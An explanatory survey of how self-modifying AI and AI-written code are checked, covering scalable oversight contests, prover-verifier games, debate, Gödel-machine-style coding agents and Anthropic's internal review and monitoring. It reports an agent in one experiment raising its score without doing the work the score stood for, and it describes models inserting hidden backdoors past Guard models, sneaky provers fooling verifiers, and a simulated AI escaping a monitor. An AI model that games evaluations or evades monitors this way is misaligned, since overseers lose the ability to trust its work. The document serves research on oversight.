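Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old one and the new one. The training text had not included any statement that the old answer was now wrong. The experiment covered only facts, but if retraining affects an AI's standards in the same way, the AI might act on its new instructions and still approve changes that only the old ones allowed.

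### Reviewers against saboteurs

Reviewing is harder when the writer is trying to hide something. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with contests in which one language model, called the Houdini, tries to get something past another, called the Guard. Scalable oversight is the attempt to let weaker systems, or people, supervise stronger ones.

In the code contest, the Houdini takes a Python program written for a programming competition and inserts a backdoor, or hidden behaviour. The Houdini cannot see the program's original tests, and the Guard reads the altered program with its comments removed. The Houdini wins if the altered program still passes those tests, gives a wrong output on some input that the Houdini names, and is not flagged as suspicious by the Guard.

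Engels and colleagues gave each model one score as a Guard, G, and another as a Houdini, H, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. They then compared these scores with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

Models with higher general ratings were better at inserting backdoors but only slightly better at detecting them. If that pattern held for all code and all models, checking would fall behind writing, and the optimistic argument would fail.

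Some details make this less alarming. The Guards started well ahead, and even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half their games against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis won more often only because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection, so the steep line mostly reflects models getting better at writing code that works. However, the programs were short and confined to a single file, and people would often have found the backdoors obvious. A large codebase has many more places to hide one. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are also well behind those of 2026, and neither line will necessarily continue.

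Engels and colleagues ran three other contests. In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In the wargame, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping. The researchers extended the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points above the first Guard's.

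| Contest | Change in skill as general rating rises | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor code | Both rise, the Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Both rise, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Wargame | The Guard rises, the Houdini hardly changes | 9.4% |
| Debate | The Guard rises, the Houdini hardly changes | 51.7% |

The figure for debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

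These estimates allow for a chain of Guards, in which each Guard oversees a somewhat stronger model that then becomes the next Guard. A self-modifying AI that checks each successor forms such a chain. Every check has to succeed, so a longer chain has more chances to fail, but each Guard oversees a model closer to its own strength.

Whether shorter steps help depends on whether the Guard or the Houdini has the advantage when their general ratings are equal. Suppose that skill in the contest rises point for point with general rating, and that the last Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard. If the two are evenly matched at equal ratings, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps of 200 points only 6 per cent. If the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ratings, a single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time, two steps 58 per cent and four steps 52 per cent. Small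 changes therefore help, up to a point, if an AI is much better at checking code than at writing it, but they don't help if it is equally good at both.

### Mistakes that writer and checker share

Even without any sabotage, a bad change can get through if the writer and the checker share a mistaken belief.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models are in their mistakes. Two models that are each right on 90 per cent of questions will agree on most of them for that reason alone. Their measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond what chance would produce between models of that accuracy:

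similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The measure counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong answers, so a high score means they tend to make the same mistakes.

Nine models then judged written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another company. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model scored 51 per cent.

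Earlier studies had found that models favour their own outputs. Goel and colleagues' result shows that using a different model as the judge may not be enough to correct this bias. They also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided.

If that trend continues, better checkers could let more faults through. Suppose a writer and a checker each get 10 of every 100 questions wrong, and make the same mistake on 3 of them. The check then misses 3 wrong answers. If both models improve until each gets only 5 wrong, but they now make the same mistake on 4, the check misses 4. These numbers are invented, and the study used multiple-choice questions rather than code reviews, so nobody knows whether the trend is strong enough to have this effect on software. But the example shows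 why a checker should be judged by how often it catches the faults of the particular writer it checks, rather than by its average accuracy.

An AI that checks its own work is the extreme case. It can still catch careless slips, which vary from one attempt to the next, and checking in several ways helps a little. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed three different checks by the same 72-billion-weight model, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

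A weaker model that makes different mistakes may add more. In another of Goel and colleagues' experiments, small models were trained for a task and then labelled examples to train larger models. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the smaller models' 79.2 per cent. They improved most on tasks where their mistakes had differed most from those of the smaller models. A self-improving AI might therefore benefit from an unrelated, less capable checker, provided that the checker can follow the code.

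### Training a writer to be checkable

Developers can train a model to produce work that a weaker reader can check, instead of looking for a stronger reader. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to do this with school mathematics.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from before the training. The researchers worried that a very capable AI might also write code that is hard to follow, and gave a highly compressed sorting program as an example.

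Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its training computation. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of both from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the sneaky role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

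The verifier trained on tricks that had fooled it in the previous round, so the sneaky prover had to keep finding new ones, which took more and more training. Meanwhile, the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and stayed readable, and people judged them faster and more accurately in later rounds. Although no human readers took part in the training, solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, which Kirchner and colleagues had not expected.

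The method achieved only about half the improvement in accuracy that came from rewarding correct answers alone, a loss they call the legibility tax. Another group reads the results as about 60 per cent accuracy instead of 80.

The game also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspected that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. When an AI checks its own work, the verifier and prover are similar in this way. This experiment and the one on shared mistakes suggest that being as capable as the writer may not be enough to make an AI a good checker.

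Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. The solver can solve the problem by any method. The translator then rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it, and must keep the same final answer. The solver was right on 57.0 per cent of the test problems and the translator on 56.9 per cent. A prover that they trained with a method close to the older one was right on 22.3 per cent, though Kim and Lee acknowledge that it may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. The models and problems were small-scale, and no people tested whether the translations were easier to read.

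The approach is promising for mathematics because each version ends in a single answer, and anyone can see whether the two match. It is harder to apply to programs. If an AI writes a fast, opaque routine and then translates it into readable code, the two versions have to behave the same on every possible input. Proving this is feasible for some programs, as it is for compilers. Without a proof, people who read and approved the readable version couldn't be sure that the fast version, which the computer runs, does the same thing.

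### Letting a second AI find the flaw

People could also judge a program too long to read if somebody showed them the line that mattered. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in short statements while a person decides which has given the most true and useful information.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI proposes a large change to a program, and another says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing what it does, step by step. The second disputes one step, saying that a library of ready-made code called there doesn't behave as claimed. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different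 version from the one in use. A person can settle that by looking up a version number, without reading the rest of the change.

In effect, the debaters turn a claim about the whole program into a search for one counterexample, which is easy to check. The method works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. In the original theory, debaters had unlimited computing power, so the honest one always could.

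In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems under such rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to split into prime factors. Quick tests show that the number is not prime without finding any factors. The dishonest debater nevertheless argues that it has none, in two steps:

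1. It has no prime factor smaller than some number X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one step is false, but identifying it would take much of the work of factoring the number, so it can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof behind the quick test. A judge who follows either argument down to its details will almost always reach a true step.

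Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone for long, since factoring is obviously harder than the test. Their physics debaters used a more general method. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then does the same with other claims. After ten independent claims, the chance that all are true is only about one in a thousand, so at least one is almost certainly false, but neither the debater nor the opponent knows which.

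Honest arguments can look the same. An expert may know the answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, and has to replace them with a long chain of small steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the difficulty in terms of computation. Reasoning that is short in a form an AI can judge may be too long for the AI to write out in a form people can judge. Debate was supposed to avoid writing it all out by exploring only the disputed parts, but a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in those parts.

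Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support arguments short enough for a debater to find a single flaw, and arguments robust enough that the conclusion would be wrong only if there were many flaws, in which case random inspection would find one. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Deciding whether a large self-modification is safe could easily be one of them, if its safety depends on thousands of details all being right.

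Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. In their version, one AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose an estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the prover's code fails somewhere neither AI can identify, the estimator can give low probabilities throughout, and the prover won't be able to show that any of them is unreasonable. An honest estimator can therefore win on average without using much more computation than its opponent.

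This protection can make an honest prover lose. Suppose a program is safe only if 100 separate claims are all true, and the estimator reasonably gives each claim a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all the claims hold is 37 per cent, and the prover loses even if the program is safe. To win, it needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. If the program would be safe as long as at least 90 of the 100 claims held, the same doubts would hardly affect the result.

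Stability proved easy to define incorrectly, which led to a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version. Three co-authors found and corrected it. The protocol also remains theoretical. One researcher praised the mathematics but thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are.

If developers used this rule to approve self-modifications, an AI would have to favour designs with many tests and overlapping safeguards. It would have to give up some compact designs in which every part depends on every other, including safe ones, because nobody could tell them apart from designs with a hidden flaw.

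## 2025 and 2026: agents that rewrite their own code and keep what tests well

The AI systems that rewrote their own code in 2025 and 2026 approved a change by running the changed program on a set of tasks and looking at the score, rather than by debate or proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that several later systems build on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold that lets the model read, write and run code. The model stays frozen, which means that its weights never change, so an agent can edit only its scaffold. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round has five steps:

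1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first holds only the starting agent. It favours agents with high scores and agents that have produced few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
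4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to 200.
5. The program adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, the program discards it.

The fifth step accepts agents that score worse than their parents. The score affects only how often an agent becomes a parent and which agent counts as the best at the end. This helped in one run, where the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line.

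### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. Both give an agent a software project and an instruction, and test whether its edits carry out the instruction. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. On a small set of Polyglot tasks, the figure rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The gain was smaller on the full Polyglot benchmark, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, probably because an agent chosen for its high score on a few dozen tasks got part of that score by luck.

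The researchers also ran versions of the system with one element missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (small set) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the fourth row, the starting agent wrote every change, and the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Those 19 points came from trying many changes and keeping a record of them, and the other 11 came from agents becoming better at changing themselves. Without an archive there was almost no gain, because one bad rewrite spoiled every version after it.

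Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still do basic code editing, which the next rewrite would require. Agents had written the harmful changes themselves, in ordinary Python, and evidently had not foreseen the damage. The system kept working because the agents could not edit the program that tested and stored them.

Successful changes were easy to understand. One let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace a single phrase instead of the whole file. Another had the agent attempt a task several times and use a second model to choose the best attempt. A programmer could read each edit, and the archive recorded which agent had made it. But nobody had to read an edit before it took effect, because the benchmark and the fixed program determined which edits were kept.

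Zhang and colleagues gave up proof because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to such a system helps. In their example, even a tool for running tests might not help a coding agent, because a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, and the effect depends on how the model was trained. Schmidhuber's original machine would need axioms, which nobody can write, describing how the language model responds to a new tool.

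A scaffold that tests well with one model may not help another. When the researchers put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best SWE-bench scaffold, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent in the original scaffold. The best Polyglot scaffold hardly helped other models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8. The researchers count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot scaffold seems to have suited one particular model.

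### What a benchmark leaves out

In a side experiment on reducing a model's false claims, one agent raised its score without doing the work that the score stood for.

A benchmark used in this way is a specification, and the search rewards anything that satisfies it. The benchmark is therefore a weaker check here than it would be on a single change written by someone who had never seen the results. Each new agent comes from a parent that has read its own logs, and the highest scorers have the most offspring. If an edit raises the score without improving the work, a longer search is more likely to find it, and agents with that edit will become parents more often.

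Someone who reads such an edit may notice that it raises the score without serving the intended purpose. People can review eighty agents, but a system that produced thousands a day would need automatic reviewers, with the weaknesses that Engels and Goel found.

Coding benchmark scores are also weak evidence of whether an agent writes secure code or how it behaves when asked for something harmful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changes chosen only for their scores could introduce vulnerabilities, and that many rounds of self-modification could make an agent's logic hard to interpret. They ran everything in a sandbox with time limits, monitored the changes and found no harmful behaviour. They also suggest including safety in the score, which would work for the kinds of safety that people can already measure.

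### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks is also good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by measuring how well each system's criterion for picking parents correlated with the best score that an agent's descendants later reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

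Their own machine rates an agent by the results of its whole family:

value(a) = S(a) / (S(a) + F(a))

S(a) is the number of tests that agent a and all its descendants have passed, and F(a) is the number they have failed. Suppose one agent passes 4 tests out of 10 and its two children pass 7 out of 10 each. Its value is 18/30, or 0.6. Another agent passes 6 out of 10, but its two children pass only 3 each, so its value is 12/30, or 0.4. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the second agent as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the first. The new measure's correlation with later success was 0.78 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot.

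The machine uses the formula to choose a parent, but with some randomness. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that the record of the agent's family makes plausible, and the agent with the highest draw writes the next change. A family with few results has a wide range, so one of its agents sometimes gets the highest draw, which gives the family a chance to produce more results. Every child joins the tree, so no individual change needs approval. At the end, the machine returns the agent whose own test record best supports a high success rate, so an agent that passed 60 of 80 tests ranks above one that passed three of three.

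Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that knew the true value of every family could accept and reject changes exactly as a Gödel machine would. They assume that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. The real machine can only estimate these values from several hundred test results, and the theorem does not establish how accurate the estimates must be.

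In a direct comparison, both systems started from an agent that solved 40 per cent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent (34 tasks) and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 per cent (32 tasks). The difference is too small to show much, though the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time.

A longer run raised the score on the full 500-task SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of the benchmark, from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The researchers then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used. It solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 for its ancestor and 39.6 for a leading human-designed agent running on the same model. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to unseen tasks, where the gain was 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 on the tasks that had guided the search.

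The edits are again ordinary code that people can read but don't have to. Judging an agent by its descendants is less short-sighted than using only its own benchmark score, but the descendants take the same kind of test. If a productive agent has a security flaw that doesn't lower its coding score, all its descendants will inherit the flaw and the agent will still be rated highly.

### A budget for mistakes

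Neither machine limits the chance of mistaking a lucky result for a real improvement. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a rule that does. A candidate first goes through informal trials. If it looks promising, the machine freezes it and compares it with the current system on fresh cases. Let W be the number of cases that only the candidate gets right, and L the number that only the current system gets right. If the candidate were no better, W would be at best like the number of heads in W + L tosses of a fair coin. Let p be the chance of getting at least W heads. On the kth formal comparison, the machine accepts the candidate only if

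p ≤ δ / (k(k + 1))

Here δ is the total risk that the operators will tolerate over the machine's life. The limits for successive comparisons are δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, which add up to no more than δ, however many comparisons there are. The chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the chance that the machine will ever accept a change that is no improvement is at most δ.

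Suppose that δ is 5 per cent. In the first comparison, the candidate alone succeeds on 9 cases and the current system alone on 1. The chance of at least 9 heads in 10 tosses of a fair coin is 11/1,024, or 1.07 per cent. This is below the limit of 2.5 per cent, so the machine accepts the candidate. A second candidate then beats the first by the same 9 cases to 1. The evidence is just as strong, but the limit is now 0.83 per cent, so the machine rejects the second candidate. A result of 10 to 0 has a chance of about 0.1 per cent, which the machine would accept up to the sixth comparison but not at the seventh.

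In a 2026 revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues apply the rule to a network that classifies pictures. They trained the first candidate further at a lower learning rate, which makes each weight adjustment smaller. On 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, only the candidate was right 3,941 times and only the old network was right 954 times, so the machine installed the candidate. A second candidate had looked 0.4 points better in development, but in the formal comparison it won 401 cases and lost 405, a p-value of about 0.57, so the machine kept its existing network.

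Nobody could have judged either candidate by reading its weights, but the comparison needed only the answers.

With each comparison, the protection also makes the machine less likely to accept a real improvement. By the tenth comparison, the limit is 0.05/110, or about 0.045 per cent. In one simulated case, a candidate with a small but real advantage had a 29 per cent chance of acceptance under a constant 5 per cent limit but less than a 5 per cent chance under the tenth limit. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the evidence from each comparison has a fixed ceiling, the machine will accept only a finite number of changes, so it eventually stops improving.

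The experiments support fresh comparisons more clearly than they support the budget. In 76.5 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs of a simple numerical task, quick trials alone led the machine to accept at least one useless or harmful change. The budget rule avoided such mistakes in every run but used about nine times as many evaluations. A constant 5 per cent limit on fresh cases also avoided them in every run, with fewer evaluations than the budget rule.

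The guarantee covers only the average score the operators chose. It does not limit rare disasters, correct a badly chosen score or hold if the system meets different kinds of cases. It also requires a protected layer that the machine can't rewrite, which contains the evaluator, the fresh cases, the acceptance rule and the record of the remaining budget. A certificate issued under the old rule does not authorise a change to that layer, so the machine can't approve a better checker.

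### AlphaEvolve and exact specifications

Automatic evaluation is strongest when the score measures the actual goal. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluator to score them. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve changes the program it is working on but keeps its own search procedure fixed. It modifies itself only indirectly, when it improves the software or hardware that AI models run on.

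One of its results is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best previous method that was equally general needed 49. The steps look arbitrary, but anyone can confirm them by expanding the algebra and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication. This check covers every possible input, so there is no need to test a sample, much as with the opaque formula for the average of two numbers.

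AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it did. It rewrote the circuit's description to remove some unnecessary bits. The new circuit had to pass automatic checks that it was functionally correct, and the chip's designers confirmed this themselves. The change was short enough to read. This is the specification "chooses as before" applied to hardware. The checks established that the circuit still did its old job, but they didn't test whether a different job would have been better.

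Few of the things that people want from an AI come with an evaluator this exact, and even a coding benchmark is looser.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine follows a fixed procedure to turn test logs into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and another rewrites the program, including its own code. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed, as does the method of choosing parents, except in some preliminary experiments.

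The researchers wanted a system that could improve at work other than coding. Skill at coding helps an agent rewrite its own code, but skill at a task such as writing poetry does not. In one task, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, and the best hyperagents reached a median of 71 per cent on unseen papers. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand reached 59 per cent, though the difference was not statistically significant.

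Some hyperagents built their own aids for checking. One wrote a module that recorded every version's score and calculated whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. Another kept notes, in which it wrote that one revision had overcorrected, so that it was accepting 94 per cent of papers and its accuracy had fallen from 61 to 52 per cent. The next version set stricter criteria. This is a modest form of self-verification, because the agent diagnosed a bad change and tried to repair it, but it learned of the fault from scores supplied by an outside program.

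The rewriting skill also carried over to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, a rewriting part that had developed on other tasks raised the score from 0 to 63 per cent, while the starting agent's rewriting part produced no improvement. The advantage was mostly speed. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that had started from scratch reached 61 per cent, and those that had started with the developed rewriting part reached 64.

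This system, too, accepts changes based on automatic scores, and the researchers have published every edit and log for people to inspect. The score for the conference task measures agreement with past decisions, so it can't show whether an agent would write a good review or has copied the reviewers' prejudices. Zhang and colleagues hid the final test tasks from the agents, but they point out that an agent could still learn to game the scores it trains on. They also warn that such systems may change faster than people can audit them.

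Other systems from 2026 allow narrower changes. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* introduces Recuris, which rewrites only the components that control an agent's memory. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which rewrites the policies an agent uses to explore possible solutions.

| System | What may change | What stays fixed | What approves a change | What the test can miss |
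|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | All the agent's code, including the part that rewrites it | The model, the tasks, the scoring and usually the choice of parents | Scores on the tasks | Anything the scores don't reward |
| Recuris | Four memory components | The model and the improvement procedure | Repair of the failed tasks with no loss on a held-out set | Faults that appear in neither set of tasks |
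| Dream-RSI | Exploration policies | The coding agent | Results in replays of earlier searches | Situations unlike those in the earlier searches |

Recuris has the strictest of these rules, since a change must fix a known fault without doing harm elsewhere. It also traces each failure to a particular component before changing anything, which should make its changes easier for people to follow than a general rewrite. Dream-RSI likewise states its exploration policies explicitly.

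All these systems bar the agent from changing the evaluator. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) includes this restriction in its self-modification prompt, which instructs the agent to make one focused change and leave the tests, the evaluation and the program that runs the evolution alone. This works only if the agent obeys, so a developer who doubts that it will would also have to make those files impossible to edit. Zhang and colleagues write that a fixed evaluator makes their experiments safer and more stable but rules out full self-modification. Because a separate program decides which changes to keep, these systems don't require the agent to verify its own rewrites, as Yudkowsky demanded of a self-improving AI. They also avoid the Löbian obstacle.

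The headline scores may overstate how much the rewriting achieves. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison between systems that evolved their scaffolds and a simpler method that just spends more computation on each task, with the same feedback and computing budget for both. The evolved scaffolds did not consistently do better, and their gains carried over poorly to new tasks. *Dalek* also describes STOP, a 2024 program that applied a code improver to its own code. Over successive rounds, its average performance rose when it ran on GPT-4 and fell when it ran on weaker models. Self-modification evidently requires a certain level of ability to do more good than harm, and below that level only an outside test stops the decline.

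### The case for building them

Jeff Clune defends this research in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, and he discloses that he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company to build self-improving AI. He takes the dangers seriously and has called on governments to prepare for them, but he thinks the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. He expects superintelligent AI to cure diseases, create abundance and relieve a great deal of suffering.

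Clune also believes that somebody will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so people who care about safety should be among those working on it. This common argument has a weak point, because their work may bring the technology sooner and leave less time to learn how to check it. Whether their involvement makes up for that depends on how far other developers adopt their precautions, and he offers no evidence on this.

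Clune also argues that the same kind of open-ended search that improves agents can look for their faults. He and his colleagues have built systems that automatically generate prompts to make a model misbehave, or that explore a model for unexpected abilities. Such a search could add test cases that a benchmark's designers would never have thought of, which a fixed set of tasks lacks.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), the latter also a co-author of *Hyperagents*, propose building AI that does research together with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the results. They expect this to be faster and safer than leaving an AI to improve itself, but they have no experiment that compares the two approaches. For systems that modify their own code, they list the correctness and interpretability of the changes among the unsolved problems.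 Interpretability would matter more under their plan than it does for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because code can pass a benchmark without anyone understanding it, while a human research partner has to follow what the AI has done.

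## 2025 and 2026: AI-written code that people no longer read in full

Engineers at Anthropic now leave most of their programming to Claude, and some of that code goes into building later versions of Claude. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The remaining lines include some that Claude wrote but the tracing missed, and others that ordinary programs generated, so people may have written well under a fifth of the code.

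The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

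In September 2026 Anthropic added an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index places tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages.

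Anthropic produced all these figures itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from January, observes that evidence about the automation of AI research depends on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, criticised the small sample and framing of the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. Outsiders may soon be able to check more, because Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its own staff have, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

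### The review that remains

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

Claude increasingly reviews code as well as writing it. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on the company's own history and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The existing checks had missed all of those bugs, but the test doesn't show how many bugs human reviewers catch that Claude would miss.

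Other monitors check what the agents do. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of them. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so they would not catch an accidental bug in a sorting routine.

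Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. Having people read all the code limits how fast the company can change its software, but if they don't read it all, they need another reason to trust it.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes what that something else can be. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs him, so he has a stake in the success he reports, but he also describes the failures in detail.

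Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves programmers to decide when to release each piece of memory. Bun's programmers sometimes released it too early, twice or never, which caused crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most code that uses memory after releasing it, and Rust releases memory automatically when the program has finished with it. Moving Bun to Rust would therefore let the compiler do part of the checking. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year. Claude completed the move in 11 days in May 2026, using about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices.

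Claude Code runs on Bun, so Claude was rewriting part of its own scaffold, although a person had asked for the change and decided when to install it. Claude Code has included the new version since a release on 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program.

Sumner asked for a mechanical translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible. This is roughly the specification "chooses as before", and it meant that he could reuse Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript and run against the finished program, so they don't depend on the language underneath. The work went through four stages:

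1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Other agents went through the data structures to establish how long each piece of memory had to last. Sumner read both documents.
2. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it and another applied the corrections.
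3. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, with up to 64 agents running at a time.
4. They repaired the program until it passed every test on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On one version of Linux, this meant 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

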